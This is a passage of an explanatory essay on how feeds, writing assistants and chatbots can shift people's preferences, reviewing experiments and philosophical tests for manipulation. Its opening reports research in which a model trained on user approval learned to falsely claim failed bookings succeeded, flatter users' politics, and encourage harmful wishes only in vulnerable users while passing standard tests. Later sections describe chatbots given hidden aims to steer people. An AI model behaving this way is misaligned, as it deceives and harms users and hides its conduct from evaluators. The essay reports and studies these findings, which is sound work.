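In some conversations, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking software failed and the user could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. In other conversations, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. The researchers had arranged for users who tried it to enjoy it and give better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried it. When users asked about politics,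 the model learned to agree with them, however extreme their views.

The most important finding came from conversations in which users treated the model as a therapist. The researchers designed some users to be gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and to approve when it encouraged a harmful wish, while the others approved of sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from the information it had about them and to encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

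Nobody programmed the model to look for vulnerable people, but it could get the most approval only by telling them apart from other users. Encouraging everyone would have displeased the 98%, while giving everyone sensible advice would have lost the approval of the vulnerable 2%. The effect persisted even when the model's information did not describe the 2% as gullible.

This makes the behaviour hard to find. Most people who tried the chatbot would see nothing wrong with it, and a susceptible user could not tell that others were getting different advice. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

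Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped telling lies about the ticket that users would eventually have discovered, and instead learned to steer users away from booking in a way they might never notice.

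The researchers also let a trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the model nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, although such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply.

Most of this was not preference change, because the therapy users already had their harmful wishes and the political users already had their opinions. The model came closest to changing what people wanted when they were undecided about doing something harmful, but even then it influenced only a single choice. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model trained on approval can pick out susceptible people than that it can reshape someone's tastes over months.

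Versions of Google's Gemma 2 also learned to behave badly, so the results were not limited to one model. All of these models are small by 2026 standards. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but they did not test this.

### From simulated users to real products

The researchers decided in advance how their simulated users would respond. Some tastes were easier to serve than others, articles opposing users' views made them more partisan, and a few users rewarded bad advice. The trained systems learned to exploit these features. The simulations don't show how many real people could be exploited in the same ways, or how far their preferences would move. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they had chosen a setting in which a system trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentives, and that this would not happen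 in every real setting.

A simulation cannot show what a particular product does, because a company may train its models to predict the next click, set the weights by hand, penalise clickbait and change all of this every few months. Published code can help outsiders check how a feed scores its posts, but not how a year of reading the feed affects someone's tastes.

The real effects could be smaller or larger than the simulated ones. Many people's tastes are probably harder to change than Ines's, and their friends, jobs and newspapers also influence them in other directions. But a platform can learn from billions of reactions, while the simulated recommenders worked with ten or thirty choices per user and had very little information about each one.

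The main advantage of a simulation is that a researcher can simulate the same user twice with different feeds and compare what she ends up wanting. This is impossible with a real person because she has only one history, and she may be quite sure that her tastes are her own. Researchers can instead randomly assign many real people to different feeds or chatbots and test whether the groups come to want different things.

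## What experiments show about AI influence that people do not notice

Random assignment can show that a feed changed people's opinions, but not whether they noticed. To find out, researchers usually ask the participants, but psychologists have shown that people are often wrong about why they chose something.

### Why people misread their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a survey in which 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewers asked.

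Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by finding a plausible reason, as an onlooker would, rather than by observing the cause in their own minds. The explanation is correct when the real cause happens to be the plausible one. Anna would say she eats salad because she likes it, which is the reason most people would give for their lunch.

The stocking study is weaker evidence than it seems. Shoppers probably inspected the pairs from left to right and may have favoured the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. If so, the order of inspection influenced them rather than position itself, and their denials were partly right. Ben Newell and David Shanks raised this objection in a 2014 review that questioned much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions.

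In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the fifteen rounds he used sleight of hand to give participants the other one. Participants caught only about a quarter of the swaps. For the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected, and some praised details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the swapped photograph. The researchers called this choice blindness. When they described such a swap to participants who had noticed nothing, more than four in five thought they would have caught it.

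The same group repeated the swap experiment with jam and tea in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers caught fewer than a third of the swaps. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) then tested whether such swaps have a lasting effect. They asked 140 people about political issues and secretly reversed some of each person's answers. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. A week later, their opinions were still closer to the false answers than they had been at the start. The shift was larger in people who had given arguments for those answers. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern.

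People are not always so easy to fool. Participants were choosing which of two strangers was prettier, and few people care much about that. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) found that participants caught 33% of swaps on their own but 80% when an interviewer helped them recall in detail how they had chosen. Most participants could therefore have detected the swaps if they had reflected more carefully.

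When people say that a feed did or did not influence them, they may be wrong, because they may be giving whatever explanation sounds plausible.

### Feeds with and without the algorithm

The largest experiments on feeds found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram, and gave a random group of them a feed that showed the newest posts first. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that after three months this group had used the platforms less and seen different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation had not detectably changed. In a companion experiment on about 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

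*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on X, run without the platform's help. The intervention was more targeted than reordering all posts or changing the mix of sources. The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed and used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. In one experiment, the extension moved these posts far down the feed. In the other, it added posts of this kind that agreed with the participant's own politics. Each experiment had a control group whose feed the extension did not reorder. *Science* published the work in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective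 polarization*.

The experiments lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension reordered feeds only in the last seven. The day after the experiments ended, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts rated it 2.11 points warmer than their control group did, and those who had seen more rated it 2.48 points colder.

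Piccardi and colleagues compare these two-degree shifts to about three years of change in American polarisation, but the estimates are imprecise. The true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere between 0.15 and 4.06 degrees. The two groups shifted by about the same amount, although the extension inserted an average of only 11 hostile posts a day for the second group and moved 85 a day down the feed for the first.

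Short surveys inside the feed also recorded emotions. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. Neither difference was significant the day after the experiment, but the change in feelings about the other party still was. The reordering had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. A company that tracked only engagement might therefore never learn that changing its feed had altered how users felt about the other party.

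When asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed nothing, and the others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users could not notice the reordering. They would have had to compare their feed with the one they would otherwise have seen. Participants did know, however, that they had joined a study and installed an extension. The question was also about their feeds, so it did not test whether they knew that their feelings had changed.

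Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied X's own algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, and paid them to keep that setting for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

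Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, people who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On a combined index of such opinions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

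Partisanship and hostility to the other party did not change in either direction. According to the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues change faster than political identities, which may take longer than a few weeks to shift. The result probably also differs from Piccardi's because the treatments differed. X's algorithm showed people somewhat more conservative posts, more entertainment and far fewer posts from news organisations, whereas the browser extension specifically selected hostile posts.

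Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political opinions, which matches the results from Meta. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative activists. When the researchers checked what these people would have seen on a chronological feed, 60% more of the posts came from conservative accounts than in the comparison group. People who then switched the algorithm off would still see posts from the activists it had led them to follow.

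This is plausible, but the experiment switched the algorithmic feed on for one group and off for another. The people who switched it off had been using it before the study, and may have differed in other ways from those who had chosen the chronological feed. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but acknowledge that they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

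If the explanation is right, the null results from 2020 show only that removing an algorithm for three months does not undo whatever it had already done, and feeds may still have political effects. Meta's emergency measures against misinformation around the election also complicate the results. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in 2024 that these measures made Meta's ordinary feed less typical during the experiment.

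The study of X is better evidence that a feed can influence people than that it can do so without their noticing. Participants knew which feed they had because the researchers were paying them to use it. They may not have known that the algorithm favoured conservative posts, but we can't tell from the experiment whether knowing this would have made any difference.

### Amazon's books and the difficulty of changing one's mind

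Seven weeks is a short time to change someone's tastes. Records of what people buy, watch or rate can cover decades, but they don't come from randomized experiments. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) used about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to ask whether it had become harder for customers to change their preferences. He adapted a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Bogdana Rakova and Rumman Chowdhury proposed in 2019.

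Imagine a customer, Omar, who loves thrillers and then loses interest. For each period, the measure calculates his thriller score by multiplying each of his ratings by how well the book fits the thriller category, from 0 to 1, and adding up the results. If he gives five stars each to two books with a fit of 1 and four stars to a cookbook with a fit of 0, his score is 5 + 5 + 0 = 10. The measure also calculates a normal range for him, which is the average of his recent scores plus or minus two standard deviations. He counts as having changed his preference when his score goes from above this range to below it. His Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of his scores in between. Scores of 6, 5 and 3 on the way down would give him a Barrier-to-Exit of 14, compared with 6 if he passed through only a single score of 6.

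A high barrier is meant to show that a customer had to send many signals before the system could register a change in their interests. Among about 50,000 customers who had changed a preference in this sense, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, controlling for the number of books they had rated. This compounds to about 43% over twenty years.

The ratings cannot show why it rose. Omar would get the same score whether Amazon kept recommending thrillers to him or he gradually tired of them for his own reasons. The data contain no recommendations, purchases or browsing, and Rystrøm points out that Amazon customers rate books partly to help other shoppers. Amazon's catalogue and customers also changed a lot over those twenty years, and there was no comparable bookshop without a recommender. He concludes that he has not found a "smoking gun".

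The measure also leaves out the people who matter most to the question, because it covers only customers who rated many books and whose ratings moved from above their normal range to below it. If Amazon's recommendations had kept someone reading thrillers for life, her ratings would never have moved this way and she would not appear in the results.

Long records can still reveal surprising patterns that need explaining. According to Rystrøm, a 2014 study of MovieLens, a non-commercial film site, found that the films users encountered became slightly less varied over time, but less so for people who followed the site's recommendations than for those who did not. Anyone who had looked only at the people who followed recommendations might have blamed the recommender for the narrowing.

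### Writing assistants with a slant

Unlike a feed, which influences people through what they read, a writing assistant can influence what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others saw suggested text whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word. The suggestions came from GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. For half of these participants, the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad.

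Both versions of the assistant changed what people wrote. Participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the assistant's position in any given sentence. Laziness does not seem to fully explain this, even though accepting a suggestion is quicker than typing, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves. The effect was also smaller but still clear among those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences.

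Their stated opinions also changed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction, by around 0.2 standard deviations in each case. The researchers had no record of what participants thought beforehand, so they asked at the end what people had believed before the discussion. The assistant had shifted these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some participants may have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, which would make a change of mind harder to notice.

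Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about both the assistant's slant and its effect on them. Only 10% of people whose views the assistant supported noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of people whose views it opposed. Only 34% of the first group and about 20% of the second thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. The survey asked whether suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", so some people may have agreed because they found one-sided suggestions reasonable.

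*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, some had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that favoured such tests, and others read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without it. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with unaided writing, and had a stronger effect than the list. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of the assistant's users who accepted none of its suggestions.

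In the second experiment, researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some participants wrote with suggestions from GPT-4 that favored one side. Their opinions shifted towards that side, while the control group's did not shift.

Most participants again called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most said they completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that this was "the subtlest of manipulations". Under most definitions philosophers have proposed, whether it was manipulation would depend on the intentions of whoever gave the assistant its slant. The experiment's findings would apply equally to a model that had picked up an opinion from its training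 data without anyone intending it to.

The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci said the team was very surprised, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation. She wondered whether people need a warning at the moment they see a biased suggestion. The experiment didn't test that, so other kinds of warning might still work.

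The failure is easier to understand if the assistant changes how people think about a topic while they write. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, describes them shifting from searching their memory for ideas to judging and developing the ideas on the screen. A person who knows that a suggestion is biased can reject it, but she has still been thinking about the assistant's point instead of one of her own. This would also explain why people who accepted no suggestions changed their minds. Williams-Ceci mentions other possible explanations, such as people inferring their opinions from what they have written, and her experiments were not designed to distinguish between them.

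All these surveys took place soon after the writing. Nobody knows whether the new opinions lasted a week, or whether a year of biased suggestions would shift people's opinions further. The models are also old by 2026 standards, and a newer assistant might be more persuasive or harder to bias.

### Chatbots with hidden aims

An autocomplete tool offers a few words at a time, whereas a chatbot can ask about a person's situation and adapt its advice. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss imaginary decisions with one of three chatbots. The decisions were about purchases or personal problems, such as a conflict with someone. Before and after the conversation, participants rated four options, one that was best for them and three that were harmful, such as a nonexistent product or, in the personal cases, blaming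 oneself.

The first chatbot was meant to help the user. The second had a hidden instruction to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same goal and a set of established psychological tactics to use. In the personal cases, people switched to a harmful option 12.8% of the time with the helpful chatbot, 42.3% with the second and 41.5% with the third. In the financial cases, the rate was about 60% with both manipulative chatbots. For the helpful chatbot, the paper gives 28.3% in its results and 35.8% in its abstract. With either figure, a hidden aim raised the rate of harmful switches by at least 20 percentage points.

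The tactics made little difference to people's final choices. Sabour and colleagues conclude that using a chatbot to manipulate people requires no expertise in psychology. That is plausible for a model that has learned from a great deal of human writing, but the groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage from the tactics.

Most people found the manipulative chatbots helpful. In the personal cases, 86.4% said the manipulative chatbot without special tactics was helpful, compared with 87.1% for the honest chatbot. The researchers did not ask whether the chatbot had ulterior motives, but some participants suggested unprompted that it might. In the financial cases, 13.2% did so with the manipulative chatbot without special tactics and 28.9% with the one that used them. In the personal cases, fewer than 10% did so with either manipulative chatbot, and the rates did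 not differ significantly from the rate for the honest chatbot.

These figures give only a rough idea of how many people were unaware. Some may have suspected the chatbot and not mentioned it, and others may have found it helpful despite their suspicions. In the financial cases, the tactics increased the number of suspicious people without increasing the number of harmful choices, but the increase was only from about five people to eleven, in groups of about 40.

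Participants in the experiment did not lose real money or friends. People may be more careful with their own savings than with an imaginary budget, or less careful with a chatbot they have trusted for months. The experiment also measured how people rated particular options straight after a conversation, and a change in those ratings may not reflect a change in what people want more generally. Someone misled by a chatbot into picking a useless product may still want a product that works, as she did before.

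### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such influence outside the laboratory. They used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values.

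Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might give her the false idea that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her, without her realising it, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or it might draft a public comment for her that does not express her views. The second case is closest to a hidden change of preference, because she still has the facts right but has lost touch with what matters to her.

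The researchers could seldom tell from transcripts whether any of this had happened, so they mostly measured its potential. They counted a conversation, for instance, if the user left a moral judgement to Claude. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could seriously distort the user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

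Some of these users gave up a lot of control. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the time to send them. In another, Claude told users that someone in their lives was "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them what to do about the relationship, without asking what they valued.

The researchers also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. The Transmitter reports experiments in which people trusted flattering chatbots more, were more likely to return to them, and often called them "objective" or "fair" when the chatbots were only echoing the users' own views. Training a model on such ratings could make this behaviour more common, as happened when Williams and colleagues trained models on the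 approval of simulated users.

A thumbs-up does not show that a user failed to notice the AI's influence. A person who asks for a ready-made message and gets one knows who wrote it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. People who rate replies may also differ from those who don't, and they rate a reply before they can see how the advice turns out. Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". They are among the few people in these studies who noticed for themselves that an AI system had led them away from what they wanted, and they noticed only after sending the messages.

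The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Newer models may have behaved differently, different people may have started rating conversations, or users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters. The study did not randomly assign people to use Claude, so it cannot show what these users would have believed or done without it.

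### Which influence went unnoticed

The randomised experiments differ in what they changed, how soon the researchers checked, and what participants knew:

| Study | What changed | When researchers last checked | What participants knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Feelings about the other party | The day after a week of reordered feeds | Most noticed no change in their experience of X |
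| Gauthier and colleagues | Opinions on current issues, and which accounts people followed | At the end of about seven weeks | They knew which feed they had |
| Jakesch and colleagues | What people wrote, and their opinion of social media | Soon after writing | Most missed the slant and saw no effect on their argument |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Opinions on public policy | Soon after writing | Most missed the slant, and warnings did not reduce the effect |
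| Sabour and colleagues | Ratings and choices in imaginary situations | Right after the conversation | Some suspected a hidden aim, but the researchers did not ask |

The two studies of writing assistants are the best evidence of influence without awareness, because participants answered questions about the slant and its effect on them. Piccardi's experiment shows that people can miss a change in their feed that alters their feelings. The experiment with steering chatbots probably shows influence that many people missed, but its evidence about awareness is indirect. The study of X's algorithm shows influence, but not that people failed to notice it. The Amazon ratings and the Claude conversations do not establish influence, since neither study had a comparison group to show what people would have done otherwise.

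Even in the writing experiments, participants who denied being influenced were not necessarily mistaken. In Jakesch's experiment, the favourable assistant raised the share of people who called social media good for society from 35% to 45%. If it changed the minds of only one person in ten, the other nine would have been right to deny any influence, so we would expect most participants to deny it even if all of them understood themselves perfectly. In the later experiments, however, opinions shifted by an average of nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Unless a few people moved very far, many must have moved, so some of those who completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced them were probably mistaken.

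A better test would check whether people who say an assistant did not affect them moved further from their earlier opinions than similar people who wrote without it. Williams-Ceci's second experiment comes closest to making this possible because it recorded opinions in advance. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how covert an influence is indirectly, by how poorly people understand what the system does. This approach has limits, because people who were warned before writing that the assistant was biased understood the most important fact about it, and it still changed their opinions.

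None of these experiments shows that an AI system has given anyone a lasting new preference, and nobody has yet shown that a feed can do to a real person what the simulated feed did to Ines. The experiments measured opinions, feelings and single choices, and most did so within a day. The priorities people gave to political issues in the study of X are perhaps the closest to a preference, but the researchers measured them while participants were still using their assigned feeds. Strandberg's participants kept their altered opinions for a week, but that experiment did not involve AI.

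Small effects could add up over years, or they could fade as people get used to a feed and hear other views. The accounts that people followed on X are one reason to expect some effects to last. Following a new account is a small choice that keeps influencing what a person sees, and she can fairly say that she made it herself.

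## How to judge a preference that manipulation may have produced

A feed has drawn Ines away from crafts to outrage videos, and by the tenth round she is glad it did. If the company asked whether she was happy with what she sees, she would honestly say yes. Her answer is weak evidence that the feed has treated her well, because the feed produced the taste she is using to judge it. This problem of manufactured approval means that a system that changed her completely would get a better rating than one that changed her only halfway, which might leave her with regrets.

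Forbidding AI systems to change what people want would avoid the problem, but it would also rule out much of what makes them useful. A student who asks a chatbot about whales may end up wanting to be a marine biologist. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to make children fair and self-controlled, and health services try to stop people wanting cigarettes.

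People often distinguish good influence from bad by whether they like it. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay from an online forum on AI safety, observes that we tend to call an influence "counsel" if it seems good and "manipulation" if it seems bad. That habit doesn't help us judge Ines's case, because she likes what happened to her.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which is about people whose moral judgements vary over time, makes a similar point about designing AI systems. An AI system should ideally follow legitimate changes of mind and may ignore illegitimate ones, but designers cannot tell them apart without knowing what caused the change. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for distinguishing the two.

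### Approval beforehand

Ashton and Franklin propose "preference-change consent", in which a recommender system asks a user before changing her preferences. If the system could predict how a recommendation would change them, it could tell her and let her decline, much as film ratings warn people about violence before the film starts.

The user might have several kinds of second-order preference for the system to respect. She may have a guilty pleasure, such as outrage videos that she enjoys but wishes she didn't. She may want a taste she lacks, as one of the two authors does, who dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them. She may also care how her tastes change, and be happy to learn to love opera from a friend but not from an advertiser.

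This test handles Ines well. At the start, she would probably refuse an outrage feed but might agree to guitar lessons, even though the two cases have identical numbers. The test is also attractive because it leaves the decision to her rather than the designers.

But people are often poor judges of tastes they don't yet have, and the question itself may affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research in which people formed their preferences while answering, so they ranked the same options differently when asked to choose between them than when asked to price them. A company that asked Ines whether she wanted "more passionate debate" might get her consent to the outrage feed.

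Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could cause a worse problem by changing the second-order preferences first. The feed might show Ines a month of videos about how anger keeps citizens alert, and then ask whether she would like to be angrier. Second-order preferences are usually more stable than ordinary ones, but nobody knows how hard it would be for a recommender to shift them.

If we judge a preference change by whether the person approves of it beforehand, it also matters when we first ask. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob would lose interest in conspiracy theories if his AI system stopped showing them to him. But if he already believes them when the system first learns his preferences, a system that follows those preferences has to keep showing them to him. Requiring his approval beforehand then protects any preferences that an earlier manipulator gave him.

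### Approval afterwards

Waiting for the person's later verdict has some merit. A child who hates piano practice may be grateful for it at twenty, when she knows more about playing the piano than she did at six. Kanwal and Tran call their version of this test reflective endorsement. At a chosen time, the person looks back over everything that has happened to her, and the system's behaviour is acceptable only if her dissatisfaction is below a set limit.

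For Ines, the result depends on when the company asks. After one outrage video she would still rather have crafts, but after three she would rather have outrage. If the company surveyed her in the second round, it would find a problem, but by the tenth it would find a satisfied customer. The outrage feed therefore passes the test if the company waits long enough, and it passes more easily the more it has changed her.

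Kanwal and Tran know that approval can mislead and do not rely on it alone. They add four further conditions:

- **Inner coherence.** The system should not set a person's immediate wants against her goals, her sense of who she is, or her values.
- **Bounded influence.** It should not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
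- **Empowerment.** When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Requiring accuracy and coherence could rule out the outrage feed even though Ines approves of it. The videos may mislead her about the people she is angry with, or her enjoyment of outrage may conflict with a wish to be calm. The accuracy condition matters more here, because her approval cannot correct a false belief. The coherence condition is easier to get around, because a system could remove the conflict by making her stop valuing calm.

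### Comparison with life without the system

Another approach is to ask what she would have come to want if the system had left her alone. It is not enough to compare what she wants now with what she wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a news feed would count as harmful merely for keeping its readers informed.

Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence makes the comparison precise. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences we expect a person to have at time t with the system and those we expect under some baseline. The system must satisfy two conditions:

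> Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B
>
> Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

B limits the total influence over the period. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so a system could reach that limit in one step.

If Ines would have kept her old tastes without the feed, her probability of clicking on outrage would have stayed at 0.40. The outrage feed makes it 0.10 higher after one video and 0.50 higher from the fifth onwards. Over ten rounds the gaps add up to 4.0, so the feed fails if, for example, B is 3. Guitar lessons that changed her equally would fail too. The comparison measures only how much a system changed someone, so we have to judge separately whether the change was bad.

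Choosing a different baseline can introduce that judgement. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system may be best compared with a human tutor. The guitar lessons would then pass, since a good teacher would have given Ines the same taste. But someone who uses a teacher as the baseline for guitars and an empty screen as the baseline for outrage has already decided which change is acceptable.

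A baseline of no intervention is also of little use for people whose existing preferences are the problem. Kanwal and Tran mention addiction, discrimination and violence. A chatbot that helped a gambler stop wanting to gamble would make his preferences very different from what they would have been without it, which is why he might use it.

### Learning where the preference came from

Under John Christman's test, the person judges the change after reflecting on how it came about. Ines would read a log showing that a program chose outrage because it predicted 7.5 clicks from outrage and only 6.0 from crafts. She might be disgusted and disown her taste for outrage. If she shrugs and keeps watching, the preference is her own by Christman's test, unless something has interfered with her reflection.

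Christman's account improves on a satisfaction survey because people sometimes change their minds when they learn where an idea came from. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, place it between theories based only on whether a person endorses her motives and theories based on causal history. Christman lets each person decide which causes count against a preference, so he seems not to need a general list of such causes.

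People have to judge how they acquired a preference by the values they have now. Beth, whose dean had brainwashers replace her values, might therefore approve of how she got them. We could discount her approval because the brainwashers interfered with her reflection, but then we would again need a list of disqualifying causes.

The test can also go wrong in the other direction. The forum essay on empowerment argues that people intuitively think of their wants as uncaused, so almost any causal explanation makes a want feel less like theirs. Someone who learns that a hormone from her empty stomach makes her want lunch may feel slightly "puppeteered" by it. A complete history of Ines's love of crafts, including the aunt who praised her knitting and the wet summer when there was nothing else to do, might shake her confidence in that love. It would be fairer to show her both histories and ask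 whether the one behind the outrage bothers her more.

### Choosing with more information and time

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse in "semi-ideal" conditions. She is in those conditions if someone has presented her with all the available information relevant to her choice and she has had enough time to deliberate. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet.

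The definition doesn't require the influence to be hidden or the manipulator to have intentions, so it applies to software and to advertisements that everyone recognises as advertisements. It also covers true statements. Tarsney says he trusts his navigation app so blindly that it could easily steer him past particular billboards or restaurants. If it did, and he would have preferred the direct road after looking at a map, then by this definition the app manipulated him, whatever its designers intended.

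Tarsney deliberately avoids more ambitious idealisation. Philosophers often appeal to what a perfectly rational person who knew everything would choose, but we cannot find that out, so a regulator who used this standard would be relying on his own opinions. Tarsney does not assume that people in semi-ideal conditions reason well, or even that they draw the right conclusions from what they read. He also rejects a standard based on what is actually good for people, since that would let an AI system exaggerate the benefits of exercise to get them to do it.

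An evaluator could therefore run the test with real people, comparing what they choose at first, what they choose after hearing from the AI system, and what they endorse after examining the evidence thoroughly. Tarsney estimates that doing this properly for one model would take at least thousands of hours of work, and companies can produce new variants of a model cheaply.

Tarsney wrote the definition for statements and single choices, so it must be extended to cover a feed's effect on a taste. We could ask whether Ines, after reading what researchers know about outrage videos and thinking it over for a week, would endorse spending her evenings watching them. She would probably say no if we asked before the feed changed her, but she might say yes afterwards, because information that corrects false beliefs does not necessarily remove a taste.

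The obvious fix is to ask people whom the feed has not yet changed. Unlike a comparison with life without the system, this could distinguish the outrage case from the guitar case, since people who don't play the guitar can read about it and decide that they would like to. However, the evaluator learns what people similar to Ines would endorse, and Ines may differ from them.

### Power and limited options

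Steven Lukes addressed the same difficulty in political theory in *Power* (1974). He argued that the powerful can get their way by winning arguments or keeping awkward questions off the agenda, but also by shaping what people want so that no conflict arises. He counted this shaping as an exercise of power if it went against people's real interests, meaning roughly what they would choose if they were relatively free of that power. The outrage feed would meet this condition if Ines would return to crafts once she was away from it.

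Lukes's critics asked who decides what people's real interests are. Someone who believes contented people have been fooled about what they want can dismiss anything they say, and political parties have claimed to know workers' interests better than workers do. Lukes answered that people have to decide for themselves, and that observers can look at what they do when the power over them weakens. For example, he took low-caste Indians' conversion to religions that rejected caste as a sign that they had not simply accepted their place.

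That evidence is valuable when it exists, but its absence proves little. In the model, Ines's taste for outrage does not fade, so after a month without the feed she would still want to go back. Her critics could say that a month was too short, and say the same after a year. Lukes also revised his view in 2005, accepting that power over other people can serve their interests, as a teacher's often does, so on his revised view shaping someone's wants is not enough for domination.

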